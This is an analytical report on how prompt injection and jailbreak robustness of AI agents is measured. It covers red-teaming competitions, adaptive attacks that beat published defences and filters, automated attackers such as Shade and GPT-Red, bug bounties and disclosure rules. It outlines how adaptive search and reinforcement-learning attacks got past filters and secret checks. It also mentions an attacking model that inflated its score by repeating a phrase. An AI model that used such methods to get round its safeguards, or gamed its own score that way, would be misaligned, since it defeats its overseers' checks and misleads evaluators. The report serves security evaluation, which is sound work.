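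The benchmark results can't be compared directly with the competition's rates, because participants in a competition can keep adapting their attacks to a new model. Developers also receive the competition attacks on their own models and can train against them, although Gray Swan holds some back. A newer model may therefore have improved more against familiar kinds of attack than against new ones.

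A new competition should give a better answer. Gray Swan planned to hold one every quarter. In October 2026 it opened Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the earlier sum. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. The results do not appear to be public yet.

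A low success rate in a public attack competition could mean that the models have improved, or that some of the people who could have beaten them didn't enter. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that models have become much more robust, but also that attacking agents now takes more technical expertise and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Repeating the strongest older attacks on the new models would help to distinguish between these explanations, but only for methods that somebody has already disclosed.

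## Laboratory tests with adaptive attackers

A static benchmark uses fixed payloads, so it measures resistance only to previously disclosed methods. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence, watches how the agent responds and keeps changing the payload until it works or time runs out.

Fixed and adaptive attacks can give very different results for the same model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares them on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It covers jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules, rather than prompt injection. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play worked at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the confirmed successes came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request after each refusal, and one or two rewrites were usually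 enough.

Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes an even sharper contrast between tests of Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, the researcher who published a flaw a day in August 2025, then tried his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

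With no successes in 72 scenarios, the true success rate is below about 4% with 95% confidence. Counting all 720 runs would lower that limit to about 0.4%, but ten runs of the same scenario aren't independent tests. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Rehberger's website put ordinary obstacles in the agent's way, and the agent's reasonable workarounds led it to run his code, though the site contained no harmful instructions. By a strict definition this wasn't prompt injection, so a test for injected commands alone could miss it.

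### Attacks on 12 published defences

The best-known adaptive study is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tested two of the defences against jailbreaks, where their attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time, and the other ten against prompt injection:

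| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% against both defences |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% against one, every case against the other |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to look for attacks in the text | Over 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
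| Secret check | Tests for an attack in a way the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 76% to 95% against one, every case against the other |

Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompting defences. They had succeeded 2% of the time against the training defence that adaptive attacks later beat 96% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attack. In each, a program proposes a payload, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next payload. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising payloads from earlier rounds. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model also trains on its own results to get better at attacking that defence. It had 32 sessions of five tries at each target, and it received the part of the research paper that explained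 how the defence worked. The third method calculates which small changes to the text would make the model more likely to produce the output the attacker wants. The team found this method unreliable on language models and recommends the other approaches.

The attackers didn't always need to know about a defense to beat it. One of the secret checks runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the instruction must have come from the outside text. The search attack beat this check 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know it existed, and 95% of the time when the attacker had a full description of it.

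These percentages can't be compared with the 3.2% success rate in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which counts every failed draft as an attempt. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers many tries and measured the share of targets they eventually beat. They also assumed a large computing budget, because they were testing whether the defences could be broken at all, not how much computing that would take.

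More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they solved all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the competitors collectively succeeded every time.

This comparison favours the humans because it sets the best result from hundreds of people against one program. It doesn't show that even the best competitor, working alone, would have beaten the program. Still, the program missed many weaknesses that people could find. If the search attack had been the only test, its failures would have looked like evidence that the defence worked.

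Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they can stop unsophisticated attacks. Such a filter would lead to fewer successful attacks, and so fewer reported victims, but it would do little to stop a capable attacker who had tested the payload against it.

### Anthropic's tests

AI developers now use adaptive attackers themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published with the model on 1 September, reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade combines search and reinforcement learning with ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trains it on a set of test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the same scenarios against the newest ones. In the coding test, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios.

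Anthropic ran the test with and without its prompt injection probes, which check the output of the agent's tools for planted instructions before the model acts on it. It also reported results for a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained longer and on a wider range of attacks. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded, with each model's reasoning mode on.

| Model | Earlier Shade, no probes | Earlier Shade, probes | New Shade, no probes | New Shade, probes |
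|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90% because the attacker improved. Opus 5 also went from looking much safer than Fable 5 to looking slightly less safe. A test with a mediocre attacker can therefore produce the wrong ranking of models as well as wrong estimates of how safe each one is.

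The probes greatly reduced the new attacker's success rate against Opus 5, to 18%. But in each of the 40 scenarios, at least one of the 200 attempts still succeeded.

The Fable 5.1 results are hard to interpret because a separate classifier sends requests that look related to hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the new attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, including all the successful attacks. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack, but this doesn't show that the model is nearly immune, because the classifier had already filtered the requests. If the most effective payloads also looked the most like hacking, they went to Opus 4.8 and were never tested on Fable 5.1.

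Attacks succeeded less often in Anthropic's other tests. When agents operated a screen, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, with or without probes. In the browser test, which made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never with auto mode on. However, professional testers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on newer models, so the zero success rate comes from something close to a static benchmark. Rehberger also got past auto mode in Claude Code.

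These rates describe a model that is one version old, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new model's system card.

### OpenAI's and Google's tests

OpenAI trained its own attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve by competing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), one reason was that the company's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. Constantin reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026) that OpenAI used GPT-Red to strengthen GPT-5.6 against prompt injection and decided that GPT-Red worked too well to release.

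OpenAI published results for two newer models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026). A Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives their scores on indirect prompt injection in tests that used GPT-Red as 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. If the score is the share of attacks that a model resisted, about 3% succeeded against Sol and 4% against Luna.

OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, and its own models against each other. A high score shows that this training worked against GPT-Red, but other attackers may use methods that GPT-Red never learned. GPT-5.6 Sol had this training, yet an attacker with 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark still succeeded in 20% of cases.

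*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2% of the time, the lowest rate for any model from developers other than Anthropic.

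The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it gains from finding weaknesses that other companies missed. Its method is still notable because it starts with sequences of attack steps that its researchers have found in the real world and generates variations on them. The benchmark therefore includes some of the criminals' own ideas, but only from criminals whose attacks somebody has noticed.

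### One attempt or 200

In Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeated attempts greatly raised an attacker's chance of success when the model operated a screen. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding test, all 200 attempts failed.

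The figures for 200 attempts are almost certainly the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, because they match 11 of 14 and 8 of 14, and Anthropic's more recent screen test has 14 scenarios. They don't mean that a particular email has a 78.6% chance of working. The 17.8% figure is more relevant to a criminal who sends one message to one person, and the 200-attempt figures to someone who can keep trying without being noticed, or who can practise on a private copy of the agent and send only the payload that works.

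The same data can produce both kinds of figure. In the coding test with the earlier version of Shade, 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios, or 68%. A company could quote the first number to reassure customers or the second to sell protection. Success rates after ten or 100 attempts usually fall between the two, and extra attempts raise the rate little when the weaknesses are concentrated in a few scenarios.

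Developers also mean different things by an attempt. It can be a repeat of the same payload, the next payload on a fixed list, or a new version written after seeing the last one fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts each message from a competitor as an attempt, whereas the company's 2025 challenge counted whole sessions. Other differences include:

- whether the attacker trained on the test scenarios or on the target model
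- whether the developer turned on its safeguards
- whether the test used hard scenarios or typical ones

Together, these differences can affect results more than any real difference between models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 1.0% of cases within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, and in 57% of single attempts by the new version of Shade. Both tests ran the model without probes, and in both, Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests. The benchmark used 1,804 attacks that people had made for other models, while Shade had trained on the exact scenarios used in its test.

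Even the same benchmark can give different results within a few months. Attackers' success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September against Opus 5, and from 2.8% to 6.5% against Fable 5. Anthropic's September figures include nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, which probably explains much of the rise.

Developers could make their results more comparable by reporting the cost of a successful attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models, tested under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while FAR.AI did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar figure for prompt injection would help to show which attacks a criminal could afford.

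### Automated attackers as substitutes for missing criminals

Competitions can't measure the skill of people who don't enter them, and criminals who make money from a working attack have a reason to keep it secret. Automated attackers could help fill this gap, because the owner of such a program can see which of its attacks work and which fail, and can run it thousands of times on every new model.

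Researchers can also vary the attacker's ability while keeping the target the same, which is almost impossible with volunteers. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this with jailbreaks in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, testing more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. They had the attacking models imitate human testers. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers used this pattern to predict the success rate from the capability gap.

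They conclude that human attackers, whose abilities stay roughly the same, may become ineffective against future models. If so, low success rates in later competitions could mean that the models have become too robust for the human entrants, while a criminal with a strong attacking model might still succeed. The same pattern would hinder a criminal who had only a weak model. Consistent with this, all 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B in the competition failed against Claude Opus 4.5.

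The rule may not apply as neatly to prompt injection. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Opus 5 but resisted both versions of Shade better. Opus 5 passed some requests to Opus 4.8, which makes the comparison less clear, but attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Shade also improved because it was trained more on attacking, not because it gained more general knowledge. A criminal who had spent a year attacking one kind of agent might likewise do far better than a test of general ability would predict.

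The jump in Shade's success rate is the best public evidence of how much test results can depend on the attacker's skill. A rate below 3% can reflect a weak attacker rather than a strong model. But the jump doesn't show that any criminal is as skilled as the new version, which had trained on the test scenarios. Anthropic describes these conditions as very generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

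A more basic weakness is that an automated attacker searches only where its designers direct it. In most tests, the designers choose where the payload goes, which tools the agent has and which harmful action counts as success. In the Cline attack, persuading the agent to install a package was easy. The harder part was noticing the shared cache, as Khan did, and a program that only rewrote the issue title would never have found it. Rehberger's attack on auto mode similarly depended on how ordinary software loads its files.

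The program can also get high scores in ways that reveal nothing useful about the defence. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model did this by repeating a phrase many times. The researchers had to check the successful attacks by hand.

Some of these limits come from the design of the tests and may not last. Current models are good at finding flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, have the strongest hacking abilities of any model it has released. A developer could give such a model a copy of a company's whole system and let it look for any route to money or passwords, by prompt injection or any other method. This would imitate a capable criminal much better than a program that fills in one blank in a prepared email.

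For now, an automated attacker is a reasonable substitute for a criminal's skill at writing payloads, but not for the criminal's choice of target or route. A success proves that an attack exists, but a failure may only mean that the program searched in the wrong place, so successes are more informative. Nasr and colleagues point out that no experiment of this kind can prove that a defence is secure.

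### Whether research attacks exceed what criminals do

The opposite criticism is that these tests are far harder than anything criminals attempt. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made this argument about machine learning in general in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Researchers had published many powerful attacks based on mathematical optimisation, often using gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the model's output. But evidence from industry suggested that real attackers were getting past machine-learning systems with simple tricks, so the people running those systems gave little priority to the attacks in research papers. Apruzzese and colleagues wanted researchers to define their hypothetical attackers more precisely and to consider what an attack would cost.

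That still describes the criminals whose attacks are on record well. Most payloads that web scans find are blunt commands, and the thief who took Cline's tokens copied a public test. Someone who can find an agent that obeys strangers doesn't need a search program. Developers' tests also give the attacker advantages that few criminals have, such as hundreds of attempts and an exact score after each.

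The criticism is less useful for predicting what criminals could do next. Attackers still don't compute gradients, which takes mathematical skill and access to a model's internal workings, but the search attack of Nasr and colleagues requires neither. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercially available model, to rewrite ordinary English sentences, and the team based the program on open-source software. Experts built it, but a criminal could now ask a coding agent to build something similar.

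Lower costs also give criminals a reason to abandon old methods sooner, as in the model by Allodi and colleagues. FAR.AI put the cost of a reliable jailbreak at less than $300, which suggests that attacking the weaker models has become cheap, although the figure doesn't include the work of finding a victim or moving stolen money.

An attacker who wants to practise in private still needs a copy of the victim's agent, including its tools and safeguards, or something close to one. A copy is easy to get if the target is a popular product that anyone can buy, and much harder if it is a company's internal system. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked were not proprietary, so a criminal could run them privately and see how suspicious each payload looked. If a filter runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can see the attacker practising.

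## Who joins security tests and what gets published

Any test with human attackers depends on who agrees to take part, and outsiders learn only what the organiser discloses. Researchers have interviewed people who attack AI systems with permission, and some of these attackers have described the work themselves. Their accounts explain why people join but are much weaker evidence about why others stay away.

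### What testers say about their motives

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with the people who posted most about such attacks online and asked each to suggest others. The group included employees of Microsoft and Google, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

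Most of these people attacked models for fun. Many were also curious about what the models could do, or worried about the harm they might cause. Some wanted attention on social media or a new career, and one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They borrowed ideas freely from one another, and one thought the whole community was perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter.

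None of the 28 participants expressed any interest in crime, but this is weak evidence of how many skilled attackers are criminals. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They also looked for people who shared their attacks openly, and they made harmless intent part of their definition of red-teaming, so a thief with the same skills would have fallen outside the study. Even if the 28 had been chosen at random and had answered honestly, finding no criminals among them would be compatible with a criminal share of up to about 10%. Attackers also had much less to steal in early 2023, when few people had given a language model access to their mail or money.

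Later studies have focused on people who do this work in universities and companies. Several participants in *Organization Matters* (2025) were university researchers in their twenties. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of attacks. The interviewers based their questions on what those people had published, so someone who had never published an attack was unlikely to be in the sample.

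*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme in which Anthropic invited 405 people to look for jailbreaks. Applicants rated their own experience, classing themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters. Most of those invited said they had jailbroken models before, and a "non-trivial proportion" said they hunted bounties full time. Some of those invited never became active.

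Competitions also attract people who want work. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* profiles two successful entrants in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge. Kameron, who competed as Clovis Mint, tied for first place. He worked in application security at the games company Blizzard, and Gray Swan then also hired him as a red-team engineer. His favourite task was to make a finance agent explain why cereal is a soup. In another task, he spent several hours trying different wordings against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then tried a new approach and succeeded in ten minutes. The other, Wyatt Walls, explained his methods publicly on X.

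Gray Swan chose these two people for an article that invites readers to enter its next competition, so they may not be typical. But the company has hired or contracted more than 14 winners, so a good result can lead to paid work as well as a prize. If staff can't compete for prizes, hiring also removes strong attackers from later competitions, and success rates could fall even if the models don't improve.

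### Why capable people might stay away

Some honest researchers have stayed away from security tests because they could lose their accounts or be taken to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) drew on their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues. They reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited many of the attacks researchers wanted to study, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. They admit that their sample leaves out people who never started such research, including those deterred by the legal risk.

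The same fears can change what researchers test. Longpre and colleagues suggest that some choose mild attacks on text over riskier work on tool use, where prompt injection causes harm. Many researchers also preferred Meta's Llama 2 because they could run it on their own computers without an account. This pushes public research towards open-weight models, but attacks made for a weak open-weight model mostly fail against the best-defended models, as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena showed.

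Some people who want to join security tests can't. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws. Of the 48 whose policies mentioned flaws in AI, 38% restricted who could take part, often by country. A skilled person in an excluded country can't collect a bounty and so has less reason to report an attack. This could lead some people to keep attacks secret, but it isn't evidence that anyone has.

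At least one well-known tester has objected to keeping attack data secret. In 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in partnership with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the challenge. On Latent Space's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator recalled getting through about four of eight levels before a fault in the interface interrupted him. According to the episode's summary, he then called for Anthropic to release the attack data from the challenge.

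The podcast's description has him "turning down" the challenge, but he says he took part. Both could be true if he refused to continue after the fault. He is a poor example of a hidden attacker because he publishes his jailbreaks and belongs to a group of 28 hackers who campaign for open data. If someone like him leaves a competition, the organisers lose his attacks, but the public may still see them.

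People's absence from security tests affects the evidence differently depending on why they stay away. When researchers stay away out of fear, the tests are weaker, but crime doesn't increase. Testers who object to secrecy may publish elsewhere. Only those who keep a working attack to use it are the criminals missing from the tests, and neither the interviews nor the participants' accounts show how many of them there are.

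### From a working attack to a public result

After joining a test, an attack's inventor still has to submit the attack, and a judge or company has to accept it as valid. The organiser then has to release something about it, and other people have to report the result accurately.

Organisers choose what testers should look for before a test begins. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers. Instructions ranged from a general request to make the AI misbehave to a detailed list of harms, and the time allowed typically ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. A separate experiment ran 22,500 automated attacks and varied only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions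 of it. These were not prompt injection tests, but an organiser who specifies the target in advance also limits what testers can discover.

Entrants don't necessarily submit their best work. Walls called the 2025 challenge "a race" and said his prompts were good enough to fool a leading model but weren't best practice. In the 2026 competition, entrants didn't submit about 204,000 of their attempts, so nobody judged them. Most were probably failures, because entrants had seen the agent's response and had a strong reason to submit any success. But the published rates count successes that entrants didn't notice as failures.

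A bounty hunter has to find a company that accepts the report. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the vendors had no public channel for reporting flaws, although only 8% of companies that provide AI models lacked one. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, ten included it and four excluded it. Three policies included jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Google explained the difference by saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, whereas indirect prompt injection has a victim.

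The company also has to be able to reproduce the attack. In its general bug bounty, Anthropic pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce it. OpenAI (2026) accepts third-party prompt injection in the safety bounty it opened in March, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time and makes the agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information.

The 50% rule keeps out lucky results, but it also excludes attacks that a criminal could use. A payload that works one time in five doesn't qualify. If a criminal sends it to ten people's agents, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 89%.

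The strictest confidentiality rules cover jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, where the case for secrecy is unusually strong. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays testers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions, and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Testers may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

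OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 in April for a similar discovery. Its non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, model responses, findings and communications. In July OpenAI made the bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the reward.

Terms like these take away much of the reputation a tester could otherwise gain, so by the earlier inequality a company has to offer more money to attract the same person. Outsiders also see neither the attacks nor the number of people who tried, so they may be unable to tell a failed programme from a successful one.

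Details get lost even after publication. Anyone who relied on the podcast's description would record Pliny as having refused to take part. Feffer and colleagues also found reports that mention red-teaming without describing the instructions, and they argue that nobody can interpret such results. They acknowledge a related weakness in their own review, which includes only exercises that were made public.

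### What the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena released

The 2026 competition shows how far a public sample can differ from the full data. Dziemian and colleagues published the software and scenarios, so anyone can test their own payloads on any model, but they withheld nearly all the entrants' payloads. The table shows how much material remains at each stage.

| Material | Number | Who has access |
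|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 271,588 | Gray Swan and the UK and US government institutes |
| Attempts submitted for judging | 67,634 | The same |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 | The same; partner companies receive those on their own models and on open-weight models |
| Attacks chosen for the benchmark | 2,679 | Gray Swan offers to run them on request |
| Published attacks | 95 | Everyone |

The two institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, can together check the organisers' work, but both helped with the competition.

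The 95 published attacks are about 1% of the successful ones and are not a random sample. Dziemian and colleagues released only attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model and one of the easier targets, but had failed on every closed model (one that the developer doesn't let others download). The benchmark contains 276 attacks on Qwen, so about a third met these criteria.

This rule makes the public sample weaker by design. When the researchers ran all 2,679 benchmark attacks on other models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, both closed models. None of the 95 public attacks worked on either model, because any success would have kept an attack out of the release. Someone who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with only the public attacks could conclude that it was almost immune, although attacks in the competition succeeded against it more often than against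 any other model.

A few stronger attacks could have been published by luck, because the researchers ran each one only once per model. But an attack with an independent 20% chance of success against each of the ten closed models would fail on all ten only about 11% of the time, so most attacks of even that modest strength would have stayed private.

The release is a sensible safety measure because it gives researchers real examples to study while giving criminals little that works on the most widely used agents. For the same reason, it can't show what the best entrants could do. Even the private benchmark leans towards weaker attacks, since very few of them came from attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to beat.

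### The dispute over publication

Those who favour secrecy argue that a published payload saves criminals the work of inventing one. In the Cline attack, the attacker apparently did copy a researcher's public test. But Cline acted only after the researcher went public, which is an argument for publication.

One tester interviewed by Inie and colleagues had received a complaint that publicising jailbreaks encouraged more of them. Another thought developers had to know about prompt injection because, without a fix, there were some applications they shouldn't build. Longpre and colleagues write that when the rules are unclear, researchers may share findings only with close contacts, which delays warnings and makes the work harder for others to check.

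The amount of detail published varies even within one company. Croft's article for Gray Swan reproduces parts of winning payloads from 2025, while Dziemian and colleagues describe the most widely applicable templates of 2026 only in general terms, to prevent misuse.

Companies have the strongest reason to withhold the text of an attack that still works. They have less reason to withhold one they have fixed, although a small change in wording might revive it, and it may still work on another company's model. They could publish how many people reported the same attack, how often it worked when repeated and how long the fix took without giving criminals anything to copy.

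The first of these figures would be especially useful because it would show how often people find the same weakness independently. Bounty terms tend to keep this information from the public. Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, so the second person to report one probably earns nothing, and the confidentiality agreement prevents that person from mentioning it.

### Legal protection and flaw reports

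Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would let them appeal if it did. They wanted universities or non-profits to help decide who gets access, so that companies couldn't favour friendly researchers.

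Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals couldn't gain protection just by posing as researchers, because it would depend on what a person did, which others could judge afterwards. Someone who took other people's data or failed to report the flaw would not qualify. They also argue that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves.

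Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading an early draft. By 2025, Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that didn't, which implies that only about a fifth of all 264 vendors offered one. OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty also accepts some serious flaws that don't count as conventional security vulnerabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic still decide whom to admit to their private programmes.

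Later proposals, including one by Longpre and others in 2025, concern the reports. Piao and colleagues mention calls for a standard format, legal protection and a way to pass reports along the supply chain, so that companies that build products on a model also learn of its flaws. Such sharing matters for prompt injection because attacks that beat the strongest models often work on others too. But under the competition's arrangements, OpenAI would not receive the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 unless an entrant had also used them on an OpenAI or open-weight model.

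A safe harbour also has limits that a company can't remove alone. It protects researchers from that company's lawsuits but not from criminal charges, although the US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. A company also can't give permission to attack another company's systems. OpenAI's safety bounty requires anyone testing connections between its agents and outside tools to obey the outside companies' terms of service. The theft from Grok's wallet depended on how two companies' systems worked together. A thief wouldn't ask for permission, but an honest tester looking for a similar weakness might need it from both companies.

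## Hidden exploits and disclosure in ordinary software

Companies have collected reports of flaws in ordinary software for decades, so researchers know more about what attackers keep secret and what happens once a flaw becomes public than they do for prompt injection. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a program, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can exploit before the software's maker knows of it. The studies below use a slightly looser definition and count a flaw as a zero-day until the maker releases a patch (a correction for users to install).

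### A private stock of exploits

People who hold secret exploits rarely let outsiders study them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, uses data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a private research group given the name BUSBY in the report. Ablon and Bogart believe the collection resembles what a sophisticated government might hold.

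By the end of the study, outsiders had found and disclosed the vulnerabilities behind 36% of the exploits, and 38% were still secret. Another 10% no longer worked on current versions because the maker had rewritten the code, apparently without noticing the flaw. BUSBY had disclosed 4% itself, and the status of the rest was unclear.

For the 127 exploits with suitable records, Ablon and Bogart estimated an average life of 6.9 years before disclosure. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Outsiders found 5.7% of the stock in a typical year and 0.87% over 90 days.

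The 5.7% figure probably understates the yearly risk that a secret exploit will be discovered. The 6.9-year lifespan estimate assumes a constant risk of discovery, which works out to 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5% a year. The 5.7% is a median of yearly rates that varied widely. It also appears to count exploits that had stopped working or whose status was unclear, which the lifespan estimate leaves out.

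### How often two people find the same flaw

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often a second party independently rediscovered the same flaw, using 2,679 vulnerability records. Nearly all were for flaws of high or critical severity. A flaw counted as rediscovered if a second party reported it before the patch came out.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party | Rediscovery rate |
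|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

Errors in records and counting can make these rates too low or too high. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one, so a count based on them would miss the duplicate. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues counted some duplicates that Google's own testing program had generated, and correcting this lowered the rate for Chrome.

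The two studies give different rediscovery rates partly because they compare different people. Herr and colleagues count a match between any two parties, who may be using the same tools on the same popular program. Ablon and Bogart compare the private finds of one expert group, BUSBY, with what the public later learned. BUSBY also chose flaws that were useful in real operations, which may be harder to find. Figures that the bug bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues similarly show less rediscovery of its most serious flaws (16.9%) than of those in the next two grades (28.1% and 25.8%).

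Neither study measures the overlap between what testers find and what criminals find. Ablon and Bogart say that the overlap between two groups that both keep their finds secret could be higher or lower than the overlap they measured.

### What a low rate means for testers

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, a 2023 study of Chromium and Firefox, uses the chance of rediscovery to estimate how hard a flaw is to find. If that chance is high, testers will probably find the flaws that criminals are using, and each report may take away a criminal's exploit. But testers can report hundreds of flaws and still leave criminals with almost all their exploits if rediscovery is unlikely.

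A low rate can mean that a program has many flaws or that each one is very hard to find. Fixing one flaw does little good if there are many, because an attacker can find another. Each fix matters more if there are few, but testers will seldom find the right flaw.

An attacker with spare exploits is also hard to disarm. Suppose someone holds three exploits, each with a 21.9% chance of rediscovery within a year, the highest rate in the table. If the chances are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that testers will find all three in that year. In practice the chances aren't independent, because when one flaw becomes known, other researchers look at the same part of the code.

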